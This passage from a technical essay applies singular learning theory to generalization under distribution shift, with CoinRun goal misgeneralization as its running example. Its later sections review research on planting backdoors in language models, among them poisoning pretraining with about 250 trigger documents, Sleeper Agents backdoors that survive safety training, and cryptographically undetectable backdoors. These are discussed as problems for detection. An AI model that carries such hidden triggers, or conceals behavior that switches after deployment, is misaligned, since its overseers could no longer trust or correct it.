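$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau\; P(\tau|D)\,P(\text{harm}\,|\,x,\tau,D)$$

and block the action if $\tilde\tau$ gives too high a probability of harm. They prove that with enough independent samples, this probability is at least as high as the one under the true theory. The proof requires a countable set of theories and a prior that gives the true one positive weight. It also requires that no two theories give the same distribution over observations.

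That last condition excludes exact ties, and the guarantee can fail without it. Suppose the true theory has weight 0.3 and gives a 50% chance of harm, while a rival that fits all possible training data equally well has weight 0.7 and gives a 30% chance. The products are 0.15 and 0.21, so the rule chooses the rival and outputs 30%. More data won't correct this, because the weights don't change.

A more cautious rule avoids the error by dividing the largest product by the weight of the true theory, which gives an upper bound of $0.21/0.3 = 70\%$. But nobody knows which theory is true, so one has to assume a minimum weight for it. When theories are tied, this minimum has to come from the prior because it cannot be estimated from the data.

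Any such rule also depends on finding the relevant solutions. Suppose each training run has a 30% chance of producing a coin-seeking network. Then the chance that ten independent runs produce none is about 3%. If each run's chance is 1%, the chance that ten runs produce none is about 90%, and it takes about 300 runs to bring this below 5%. The sampler that estimates the LLC can't replace additional runs, because it is designed to stay near one solution.

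Sometimes training more networks doesn't help. Izmailov and colleagues point out that each network in a deep ensemble approximates a MAP solution, so all of them have weights near zero on pixels that were always black in training. They will agree about an image with bright corners even though the posterior contains solutions that respond very differently. Their agreement comes from weight decay and small starting weights, not from the data. An ensemble of CoinRun agents could similarly agree on running past the coin, since the agents Langosco and colleagues trained generally did so.

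The exact posterior, by contrast, contains solutions that respond differently to any feature that never varied in training, including irrelevant ones such as corner pixels. A safeguard that stopped the system whenever their outputs differed would produce many false alarms. A prior that suppressed those alarms could also suppress the warning about the coin.

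## What theorems guarantee when the inputs change

Disagreement between solutions can be a sign that a learner may be wrong about a new input, but it doesn't limit how wrong. Several theorems do limit the error, and most of them concern covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same. Moving the coin in CoinRun is a covariate shift if the correct action is always the one that leads to the coin.

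When training and test data come from the same distribution, a predictor of limited complexity that does well in training will very probably do well in testing too. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that covariate shift removes this guarantee. A theorem that covers shifted inputs therefore needs a further assumption about how the training and test inputs are related.

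### Reweighting the training error

The simplest assumption is that the test density is nowhere more than $M$ times the training density. Let $e_n(x)$ be a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss at input $x$ after $n$ training samples, compared with giving the correct outputs their true probabilities. It is never negative, and its average over training inputs is about $\lambda/n$ if some setting of the network reproduces the true probabilities exactly. Therefore

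$$\int q_{\text{test}}(x)\,e_n(x)\,dx \;\le\; M\int q_{\text{train}}(x)\,e_n(x)\,dx \;\approx\; \frac{M\lambda}{n}.$$

Suppose moved coins appear in one training level in a million but in half of the levels after training. Then $M$ is 500,000. With $\lambda = 100$ and a million samples, the average excess loss in training is 0.0001 nats, but the bound on the new levels is 50 nats. Choosing between two actions at random with equal probability gives a loss of 0.69 nats, so this bound is useless. Lowering it to 0.01 nats would take five billion samples.

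If moved coins never appear in training, $M$ is infinite and so is the bound. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) excludes this case by defining covariate shift so that the training support must contain the test support.

The error can be small even when $M$ is infinite. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a setting where the error depends on how well the second moments of the two distributions match, which gives a much better bound than the density ratio. For example, suppose the model $f(x) = a\,x$ has one weight, the training inputs are normal with variance 1, and the test inputs are normal with variance 4. The density ratio grows without limit as $x$ moves away from zero, but the loss from an error in $a$ is proportional to $x^2$, so the expected loss is only four times as large in testing.

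The same model can even generalize to inputs outside the training support. If the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and every test input is 10, the loss is 300 times larger but still falls as $1/n$. This depends entirely on the true function being a straight line all the way out to 10, which can't be checked with the training data.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use distances between inputs instead of density ratios. They show that when the supports don't match, an existing type of bound is not even well defined, because it compares the correct outputs under the two distributions at inputs where one of the distributions leaves them arbitrary. Their own method pairs training inputs with test inputs so that partners are close together on average. Leaving out a technical term that smooths the pairing, the test error exceeds the training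 error by at most

$$L'L_h \times (\text{average distance between paired inputs}) \;+\; L \times (\text{average distance between their correct outputs}).$$

Here $L_h$ limits how fast the network's output can change with its input, $L'$ limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the correct output.

The same reasoning works for a single pair of levels in the linear CoinRun network. One level has the coin at distance 2 and the end at distance 10, and the other is a training level where both are at distance 6. The two inputs are about 5.7 apart, and the correct outputs, 2 and 6, are 4 apart. With absolute error as the loss, all three constants are 1 for both the coin-seeking and the end-seeking solution, so each has an error of at most 9.7. Their actual errors are 0 and 8, so the bound holds, but it doesn't distinguish the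 two goals.

We also can't determine $L_h$ from the training loss. For example, if $f(x) = a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$ and $x_3$ is always 0 in training, setting $b = 100$ makes $L_h$ at least 100 without changing any training output.

### The constant that no longer cancels

Yamazaki, Kawanabe, Watanabe and colleagues (2007), in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error When Training and Test Distributions Are Different*, worked within singular learning theory and proved an upper bound on the Bayesian error under a shift. They found that lower-order terms, which one can ignore when the distribution stays the same, become important when it changes. They also proposed a new variant of stochastic complexity (the average free energy).

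Drawing only the last sample from the test distribution shows where these terms come from. For a Bayesian learner, the loss on the next sample is exactly the increase in free energy:

$$-\log p(y_{n+1}|x_{n+1},D) = F_{n+1} - F_n.$$

This holds because the free energy is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigned to all the outputs so far, and dividing the probability of the first $n+1$ outputs by that of the first $n$ gives the probability of the last output given the first $n$.

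Let $F^{(0)}(n)$ be the average free energy when all $n$ samples come from the training distribution, and $F^{(1)}(n)$ the average when the last one comes from the test distribution. If $m = 1$, one can expand both as

$$F^{(i)}(n) = a_i\,n + b_i\log n + c_i + \frac{d_i}{n} + \cdots$$

Without a shift, the expected loss on the next sample is

$$F^{(0)}(n+1) - F^{(0)}(n) = a_0 + \frac{b_0}{n} + \cdots$$

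The constant $c_0$ cancels, and the $d_0$ terms almost cancel, leaving a remainder of order $1/n^2$. The coefficient $a_0$ is the lowest possible average loss and $b_0$ is $\lambda$, which gives the familiar excess loss of $\lambda/n$.

With a shift, the expected loss is $F^{(1)}(n+1) - F^{(0)}(n)$. As long as the loss on one changed sample stays bounded as $n$ grows, that sample can't alter the terms in $n$ and $\log n$, so $a_1 = a_0 = a$ and $b_1 = b_0 = \lambda$. Subtracting gives

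$$a + (c_1 - c_0) + \frac{\lambda + d_1 - d_0}{n} + \cdots$$

When the inputs change, neither the constants nor the $1/n$ terms cancel. Both depend on the test distribution, and the constants also depend on the prior, so $\lambda$ alone no longer determines the error.

In the one-weight model with test inputs of variance 4, $c_1 = c_0$ and only the $1/n$ term changes. The coefficient $\lambda$ is 1/2, but the excess loss on the test inputs is $2/n$, so $d_1 - d_0$ is 3/2. More generally, if $M$ is finite and the outputs are equally noisy everywhere, the density-ratio bound implies that $c_1 = c_0$ and that $d_1 - d_0$ is at most $(M-1)\lambda$.

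Outside the support, the constant dominates. An example is $f(x) = a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, where $b$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and every test input has $x_1 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$. Training leaves the distribution of $b$ unchanged. The difference $c_1 - c_0$ is 0.097 nats if the correct output is 0 plus the usual noise, and 2.35 nats if it is 3 plus the same noise. More training data reduces neither figure, and $\lambda$ is 1/2 in both cases.

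Yamazaki and Watanabe (2008), in *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift*, report that experiments support the theory. They also found that the model's basis function, roughly the shape of the units it combines, is important in some cases. One would expect this for inputs far from the training data, where a small error in a tanh unit's input weight has less and less effect because the unit levels off, while in an active ReLU unit the effect grows in proportion to the input.

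### Estimating the error after a known shift

If one knows the density ratio $r(x) = q_{\text{test}}(x)/q_{\text{train}}(x)$, one can estimate the new error from the training data. Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, give a formula for this:

$$\text{PCIC} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i)\log \mathbb{E}_w\,p(y_i|x_i,w) \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i)^{1+\tau}\,\mathrm{Var}_w\bigl[\log p(y_i|x_i,w)\bigr].$$

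The first sum is the training loss, with more weight on inputs that will be common in testing. It underestimates the test loss because the learner was fitted to these samples, and the second sum corrects for that. The average and the variance are over a posterior that multiplies each sample's log-likelihood by $r(x_i)^{\tau}$. With $\tau = 0$ it is the ordinary posterior. With $\tau = 1$ it targets the test distribution directly, but a few heavily weighted samples can make it unstable.

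Iba and Yano prove that, under technical conditions, the average of this criterion differs from the average true error by less than order $1/n$ for both singular and regular models. Calculating the criterion requires only one run of a posterior sampler.

In the experiments, 50 training inputs came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 50 test inputs came from one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. The correct output was a wave-shaped function plus noise. For a straight-line model, the criterion stayed close to the test error as $\tau$ changed, while WAIC, Watanabe's older criterion that assumes no shift, did not. For a model with a single ReLU unit, choosing $\tau$ with the criterion gave test errors close to the best available.

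This was a mild shift. The test density is never more than about 3.8 times the training density, so the training data covered the test range well. If every test level in CoinRun had a moved coin and no training level did, $r$ would be zero at every training sample. The criterion would then equal zero whatever the network did, which would look like a perfect score for a loss with yes-or-no outputs.

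Rare inputs cause a less obvious failure. If one training level in a million has a moved coin, a sample of 10,000 levels has a 99% chance of containing none. The estimate would then leave out the moved-coin levels, even if they made up half of the test distribution. The criterion would still be right on average over many datasets, because the occasional dataset with a moved coin would give that level a weight of 500,000.

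### A bound for any sequence of inputs

In his post for Goodfire, Lucius Bushnaq derives a bound without assuming anything about how the inputs arise. Their distribution can change, or an adversary can choose them. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a box in parameter space. For each input, it predicts a yes-or-no label, sees the correct label and updates by Bayes' rule before the next input.

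Choose any setting $w^*$ in the box as a reference network. Let $W_\varepsilon$ be the set of settings whose log probabilities, in bits, stay within $\varepsilon$ of the reference network's for every possible input and label. The cost of the reference network is

$$C(w^*,\varepsilon) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{volume of } W_\varepsilon}{\text{volume of the box}}.$$

Bushnaq's result for any $N$ inputs is

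$$\text{learner's total loss} \;\le\; \text{reference network's total loss} + N\varepsilon + C(w^*,\varepsilon).$$

The bound follows from writing the learner's total loss as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole list of labels. That probability is an average over all settings in the box, so dropping the contributions from settings outside $W_\varepsilon$ can only lower it. The remaining settings make up a share $2^{-C}$ of the box, and each gives the labels at least $2^{-N\varepsilon}$ times the probability that the reference network gives them. Taking the negative logarithm turns these two factors into the last two terms of the bound.

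If some accurate network takes 1,000 bits to specify at a tolerance of 0.0001, the learner's total loss over a million inputs, in any order, is at most 1,100 bits more than that network's.

The volume in this bound differs in four ways from the volume that defines $\lambda$.

| | Volume behind $\lambda$ | Volume in Bushnaq's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Drawn from the training distribution | All possible inputs |
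| Compared with | The correct outputs | The outputs of the reference network |
| Size of the difference | Average | Largest |
| Tolerance | Shrinks as $1/n$ | Any value |

A small classifier illustrates the effect of including all inputs. Its log-odds in favor of "yes" are $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, with inputs and weights between −1 and 1. The reference network has $a = b = 0$, so it gives each answer a probability of one half. The classifier matches it within 0.001 bits on every input only if $|a| + |b|$ is below about 0.0014. About one millionth of the parameter space meets this condition, so specifying weights that meet it takes 20 bits. If $x_3$ is always 0, only $|a|$ has to be small, and specifying the weights takes 9.5 bits. Covering $x_3$ therefore takes another 10.5 bits.

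Bushnaq asks whether $C$ grows like $\lambda'\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ as the tolerance shrinks, for some number $\lambda'$ analogous to the learning coefficient. In this classifier it does, with $\lambda' = 2$ over all inputs and $\lambda' = 1$ when $x_3$ is always 0. In the second case, the ordinary learning coefficient $\lambda$ is 1/2. The increase from 1/2 to 1 arises because log probabilities change in proportion to an error in a weight, while the average excess loss changes with the square of that error. Since new inputs don't cause this increase, comparing $\lambda'$ directly with $\lambda$ would overstate how much complexity off-distribution behavior adds.

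It is also unclear how to measure $C$ in a large network. Bushnaq suggests trying the sampling method that researchers use for the LLC, but that method works with an average loss. The largest difference over all inputs is much harder to find, because a sample can easily miss the input where two networks disagree most. Excluding inputs that the network will never receive tightens the bound, as in the second version of the classifier, but this requires knowing which inputs those are.

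### What a rival pays for a switch

The bound applies whichever goal is correct, since one can choose the reference network afterwards. It doesn't determine which goal the learner will follow when the inputs first change. To predict that, one has to compare the complexity of the two solutions.

Suppose solution A and its rival B give the same outputs on every input until a change, and B costs $k$ bits more than A. The data before the change don't affect their relative weight, so it stays at the ratio of their volumes:

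$$\frac{P(B|D)}{P(A|D)} = \frac{2^{-C_B}}{2^{-C_A}} = 2^{-k}.$$

For $k = 10$, the rival has about one thousandth of A's weight, and for $k = 30$, about one billionth. (The volumes also include settings that match A or B only within $\varepsilon$, which can shift the ratio by up to $2N\varepsilon$ bits after $N$ inputs. To keep this below one bit for a million inputs, $\varepsilon$ has to be below $5 \times 10^{-7}$.)

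These numbers are comparable to those for the learning coefficient. Posterior odds of $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ equal $\Delta\lambda\log_2 n$ bits, so at a million samples a difference of 1/2 in $\lambda$ gives about 10 bits and a difference of 3/2 gives about 30. Unlike the $k$ bits here, the number of bits from a difference in $\lambda$ grows with more data.

If A has the intended goal, a small $2^{-k}$ is reassuring as long as there are few rivals. A thousand rivals that each require 10 extra bits together have about as much weight as A. There could easily be that many if the switch can respond to any of a thousand signs that training is over.

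If B has the intended goal, the learner will almost certainly be wrong at first. In the earlier example of the coin on the ledge, the coin-seeking network jumps with probability 0.98 and the end-seeking one with probability 0.02. If jumping is correct, each label multiplies the odds of the coin-seeking solution by 49, a gain of 5.6 bits. Two labels overcome a 10-bit handicap, and six overcome a 30-bit one. This is why the total loss in Bushnaq's bound stays limited even when the learner starts with the wrong goal.

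A network with frozen weights gets no such correction. It would lose about 5.6 bits on every level like this one, or 5,600 bits over a thousand levels, so the bound doesn't apply to it after training ends. Starting with a million ordinary levels doesn't guarantee a smaller loss when the coin moves, because the bound limits only the total loss, all of which may fall on the first levels with a moved coin.

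The bound also assumes Bayesian learning. One participant in the discussion by Lucius and colleagues argues that Bayesian conditioning is typically a completely different learning algorithm from gradient descent, and therefore doubts that the argument explains generalization in deep learning.

### Networks and programs

Bushnaq proves a matching bound for a learner that averages over computer programs with limited running time and memory. In this bound, the penalty for a reference program is its Kolmogorov complexity on the machine used. He also offers two conjectures about how the two kinds of learner are related.

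The first is that the program-based learner predicts about as well as any network, apart from a penalty equal to the sum of the network's $C$, the length of a program that describes the architecture, and a small amount per input for rounding. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a general-purpose computer can simulate any network to any precision.

The second conjecture, in the other direction, states that a learner based on a network predicts about as well as any short program, allowing for extra error that depends on the program's length and on how much it takes to set up the machine inside the network. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since his definition of a network also covers families of polynomials. It might hold for architectures that can simulate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps.

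His attempt to prove it for those transformers failed because of unused weights. A short program leaves many units unused, and the proof would work only if their weights could take any value in the box. Bushnaq explains in reply to a reader that a very negative bias turns off a ReLU unit and leaves its other weights almost free, but the bias itself is then restricted.

If a unit computes $\max(0,\,w\,x + h)$, with $x$, $w$ and $h$ all between −1 and 1, it outputs zero for every input only when $h$ is below $-|w|$. This is true for a quarter of the possible settings of $w$ and $h$, so each unused unit adds 2 bits to the complexity. A thousand unused units add 2,000 bits, but the proof requires that they add none.

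Both conjectures, even if true, include a fixed number of bits for translating between network and machine. A few hundred bits would hardly matter for total loss over billions of predictions but could easily reverse a 10-bit or 30-bit preference between two goals. One would therefore have to measure $k$ in actual networks, for example by training some of them to contain a switch.

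## What planted backdoors show about the cost of divergent behavior

Researchers have trained many networks to have backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an odd phrase might make a language model produce gibberish. If training on a few examples can make a network behave very differently under a trigger without changing its accuracy or size, then divergent behavior seems to add very little complexity. A complexity measure would hardly penalize it, and a low learning coefficient $\lambda$ would be no reassurance about how a network behaves outside the training distribution.

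### What it takes to plant one

The best evidence on how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

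With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The loss of ability was also very small. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Its accuracy on each of eight standard benchmarks was within one percentage point of the original model's.

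In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an earlier study that made the subject prominent, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a Claude model to have backdoors and then put it through standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived, particularly in larger models, and the backdoored models did about as well on benchmarks as ordinary ones.

A backdoor may not need many weights either. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which they think very likely uses a low-rank method such as LoRA. If so, the backdoors would occupy relatively few weights.

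### Small compared with what?

Even these small differences in the learning coefficient $\lambda$ can matter in a large network, because the posterior odds depend on $\Delta\lambda\log n$, not on $\Delta\lambda$ as a share of the parameter count. A regular model with 13 billion parameters would have a learning coefficient of 6.5 billion, but a difference of just 1 between two solutions with equal losses makes the more complex one about $n$ times less probable. If each of 260 billion tokens counts as a sample, that is a factor of 260 billion, or about 38 bits in the earlier $k$-bit calculation.

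At this $n$, one unit of $\lambda$ corresponds to an average excess loss of $10^{-10}$ nats. Neither a benchmark nor the sampling estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) could detect a difference this small. The difference a backdoor makes can therefore be too small to measure, even when the backdoor is very unlikely to arise by itself.

The number of weights that someone has to change is no better as a guide to $\Delta\lambda$. Take a larger version of the silent-switch network,

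$$f(x) = a\,(b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{100}x_{100} + x_{101}),$$

where $x_{101}$ is always 0 in training, the other inputs vary independently around zero, and the correct output is always 0. If every weight is zero, the LLC is 1/2. Now change the single weight $a$ to 1. The network still outputs 0 on every training input, but it responds to $x_{101}$, and all hundred of the $b$ weights have to stay at zero to keep it quiet in training. The LLC is now 50. In the network $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, by contrast, changing $b$ also alters the response to an unseen input, and the LLC stays the same. A one-weight edit can cost nothing or 49.5 units, and the same goes for low-rank changes, since changing one entry of a weight matrix is a change of rank one.

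### How the number of poisoned samples should grow

The free energy gives a rough prediction of how many poisoned samples a backdoor needs. This is a calculation, not a claim that Souly and colleagues make. Suppose the backdoored solution fits the clean data as well as the ordinary one but has a coefficient higher by $\Delta\lambda$. Each poisoned sample favors it by $g$ nats. After $n$ samples, of which $k$ are poisoned, the posterior moves to the backdoored solution when

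$$k\,g = \Delta\lambda\,\log n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{\Delta\lambda\,\log n}{g}.$$

From 6 to 260 billion tokens, $\log n$ rises from 22.5 to 26.3, about 17%. (If each sample is a document of a thousand tokens, it rises by about 24%.) The number of poisoned samples should therefore stay almost constant, even though the data grows 43-fold.

But other assumptions give different growth. In the network $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, suppose that the trigger sets $x_3$ to 1 and that the poisoned samples call for $b = 1$. If $x_3$ also varies a little in the clean data, with mean square $s$, and the clean data call for $b = 0$, the best compromise minimizes

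$$\tfrac12\,n s\,b^2 + \tfrac12\,k\,(1-b)^2,$$

where $n$ now counts the clean samples. The minimum is at $b = k/(k + ns)$, so it takes $k = ns$ poisoned samples to get even half the intended response. That number grows in proportion to the clean data.

If $x_3$ is always zero in the clean data, those data provide no evidence against the backdoor. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1 on $b$, the posterior mean after $k$ poisoned samples is $k/(k+1)$. Nine poisoned samples bring it to 0.9, regardless of the number of clean samples.

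| Effect of the backdoor on the clean data | Poisoned samples needed | Increase from 6 to 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the loss by a fixed amount per sample | Proportional to $n$ | 43-fold |
| Same loss, higher $\lambda$ | Proportional to $\log n$ | About 17% |
| None, because the direction is exactly flat | Constant | None |

The pretraining results are strong evidence against the first row. If the model trained on 6 billion tokens needed more than 100 poisoned documents, proportional growth would mean that the model trained on 260 billion tokens needed more than 4,300, but 250 were enough. (The model trained on more tokens was also larger, which may have helped it learn faster from each document.) The results can't distinguish the second row from the third, because Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, and a 17% increase would be too small to detect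 with those values.

That leaves $\Delta\lambda$ very uncertain, because the same 250 documents are compatible with both the second and third rows. Suppose each poisoned document favors the backdoored solution by 100 nats, which seems possible for several hundred random tokens. If the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, the second row implies a $\Delta\lambda$ between about 380 and 950 at 260 billion tokens. Even the higher figure is less than a ten-millionth of the parameter count. But without any poisoned documents, a $\Delta\lambda$ of 380 would put the odds of the backdoored solution at about one in $10^{4300}$. Under the third row, $\Delta\lambda$ is zero and there is no penalty.

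Other work gives some reason to expect backdoors to lie in nearly flat directions. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear models with squared loss, a trigger of given strength has the most effect along the direction in which the data vary least, because the clean data constrain the model least there. It also reports the same pattern in a deep image classifier. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) argues more generally that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in directions where the loss on trusted data is flat, because otherwise it would reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and standard tests would probably catch it.

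The loss is probably not exactly flat in the directions that remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor, and that fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples almost removed one that made a model comply with harmful requests. Plain gradient descent would not have moved the weights in a direction where the loss was exactly flat, but weight decay could also be part of the explanation. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) also links the effectiveness of backdoors to a classifier's complexity and describes defenses that work by reducing that complexity, as one would expect if backdoors require some extra complexity.

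### Does the formula fit?

Fine-tuning offers a wider range of $\log n$. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, over which $\log n$ grows by 67%. They fitted the share of successful attacks, as a function of the number $k$ of poisoned samples, by

$$0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

Solving this for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The number grows roughly as $\log\log n$, which is slower than the calculation predicts. For pretraining, their fitted formula doesn't depend on $n$. They warn that many formulas behave alike over the range they studied, and that small changes to the data could lead to a different one. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success was between 50 and 90 at all three dataset sizes, which doesn't rule out a 67% increase.

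It is also unclear what $n$ should count in fine-tuning. If it includes the pretraining data, adding 100,000 examples hardly changes $\log n$, so the calculation predicts a nearly constant number here too.

A more serious problem is that the number of poisoned samples required depends on things the formula leaves out. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90, a much larger effect than any they found from adding clean data. The position of the poisoned samples in training also mattered, whereas a Bayesian posterior does not depend on the order of the data.

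Gradient descent can explain a constant number of poisoned samples without reference to the posterior. When $x_3 = 0$ in the clean data and $a$ is already correct in $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, each step on a poisoned sample closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between $b$ and 1, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Steps on clean samples don't change $b$. Starting from zero, $b$ reaches 0.8 after about $1.6/\eta$ poisoned samples, regardless of how many clean samples come in between. This also explains the direction of the learning-rate effect. The near-constant number therefore agrees with the free energy calculation but is only weak evidence for it.

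### Affordable is not the same as rewarded

In these experiments, the backdoor lowered the training loss on every poisoned document. They therefore show that a network can learn divergent behavior when it lowers the loss, but not that such behavior arises when it doesn't. With $k = 0$, the term $kg$ disappears and only the penalty $\Delta\lambda\log n$ remains.

The end-seeking agent in CoinRun, unlike a backdoored network, learned to run past the coin even though nobody added levels that rewarded this. A backdoored network has the ordinary behavior plus a switch, so it is probably more complex than the ordinary network. The end-seeking goal replaces the intended one and may well be simpler. Backdoor experiments are therefore much more informative about goals like "collect the coin until deployment, then go right" than about "go to the end".

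Poisoning can also make divergence seem harder to produce than it is, because it has to produce one particular behavior. In $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, bringing $b$ to 1 takes evidence, but almost any random initialization makes $b$ nonzero. An unpoisoned network could respond to a new input in a vast number of ways, most of them useless to an attacker. If even a small proportion of these leave the clean loss and $\lambda$ unchanged, some unplanned divergence is likely, even though any specific backdoor is unlikely.

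Training can fail to find a backdoor even when the backdoor has a short description, as Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker tried to teach four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a fixed reply to half of all possible lists, called triggers. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models classified between 86% and 94% of new lists correctly. In the hard version, the attacker multiplied the 16 numbers by 16 secret weights, added the results, and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if this remainder was at least 512. The models memorized most of their training examples in this version, but they classified only 50% or 51% of new lists correctly,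 which is chance.

The 16 secret weights take 160 bits to write down. A Bayesian learner that considered only rules of this form could probably identify them from a few hundred labels, since each label can supply up to one bit. The networks had thousands of labels and learned nothing that generalized. So some backdoors have short descriptions, but training still fails to install them, even when it rewards the backdoor behavior. Parity, discussed earlier in relation to what gradient descent can find, is the same kind of obstacle.

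### Networks trained to fail

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose directly tested whether a volume measure detects divergence. They trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10 photos. They trained one normally and added a term to the other's loss that encouraged it to do badly on a separate "poison" set of images. The second classifier therefore reached a low loss on its ordinary training images but generalized poorly.

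They measured the stricter variant of basin volume, which limits changes in a network's outputs. The poisoned network had the smaller volume, even when they used only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when that network's losses on the poison set and on ordinary held-out images moved apart.

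This is good evidence that different behavior on other inputs can change the geometry around a network, as measured on its training inputs. But the word "poisoned" is misleading, because there was no trigger. The network had to fail on a particular set of photos that resemble the ones it had to get right. That is more like memorizing a list of scattered exceptions, which should take far more information than a switch with one simple condition. The earlier calculation with seven-bit functions showed the same contrast. The poisoned classifier's small volume therefore doesn't imply that a simple backdoor would also have a small volume.

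The result also concerns the constant $c$ in the volume law more than the exponent. For thresholds between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ nats, the measured volume grew roughly as the threshold to the power $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, as in a regular model. If both networks have this exponent, the difference in their volumes comes from $c$. The paper suggests that the exponent is so high because the method limits changes in the outputs instead of the loss, or because the normal prior cuts off the flat directions.

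The accuracy of these volume estimates is uncertain. The method measures how far the weights can move from their trained values in random directions before the outputs change too much. In millions of dimensions, random sampling almost always misses the directions that allow the most movement, so a simple estimate can be too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Sampling more often from directions in which the outputs change slowly raises the estimates considerably, but the poisoned network had the smaller volume with or without this correction. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors, but they did not test a network with a trigger.

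### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography limits what any complexity measure computed on training data can predict. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly keeps a key. With the key, the company can alter any input slightly so that the classifier changes its answer.

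Their first construction works for any classifier. It adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest and, if so, determines the output. Under standard assumptions, producing a valid signature without the key is computationally infeasible, so only someone with the key can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The component is small. In one version, it adds no depth to a network with at least four layers. But the component is present in the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it, so this construction doesn't rule out a complexity measure that would detect it.

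The second construction is harder to detect but covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random. The company follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under assumptions about the hardness of certain mathematical problems, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even if it has all the weights and all the training data. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the network.)

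The theorem implies that any complexity measure an efficient program can compute from the weights and the data must have almost the same distribution of values for backdoored and clean networks. This includes estimates of the LLC and of basin volume, as long as they run in reasonable time. If a measure were above some threshold for 90% of backdoored networks but only 10% of clean ones, comparing it with the threshold would tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. Evaluating the network on more inputs doesn't help either if an efficient program can generate those inputs without the key. The exact learning coefficients could still differ, but then no efficient algorithm could calculate them accurately enough to reveal the difference.

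Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network as a slightly deeper one that gives the same output on every input but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. The new network is redundant enough to tolerate a change in any single weight. The LLC and basin volume describe what happens when weights change, so someone who designs the weights by hand can alter the geometry these measures depend on without altering the network's behavior.

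These results rule out a general guarantee that a network with a reassuring score has no hidden behavior. They provide little evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction for simple networks a proof of concept. They note that developers normally go on to train the initial random weights by gradient descent, a step the construction doesn't cover.

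Kaneko proves that the cryptographic obstacle disappears when a backdoor enters only through the labels of training examples. A training procedure that installs such a backdoor has learned to recognize the trigger, so anyone with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the trigger condition about as accurately. In the easy version of the number-list experiment, a second set of models trained to recognize the trigger classified 85% to 93% of new lists correctly, close to the attacker's figures.

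This is encouraging for behavior that training itself has produced, but it requires labeled examples that include the trigger. A researcher with only clean training data has no such examples, and if the divergence is unplanned, the trigger may be unknown.

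## Measuring degeneracy on other data: refined coefficients and susceptibilities

Researchers usually calculate the local learning coefficient (LLC) from the training loss, so it does not depend on inputs outside the training distribution's support. They can also calculate it from the loss on a different dataset, by keeping the trained weights and measuring how that loss rises as the weights move. Elliott and colleagues did this for their mouse agents, using levels with the cheese in the corner. For CoinRun, the obvious choice would be levels with a moved coin.

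### Refined coefficients

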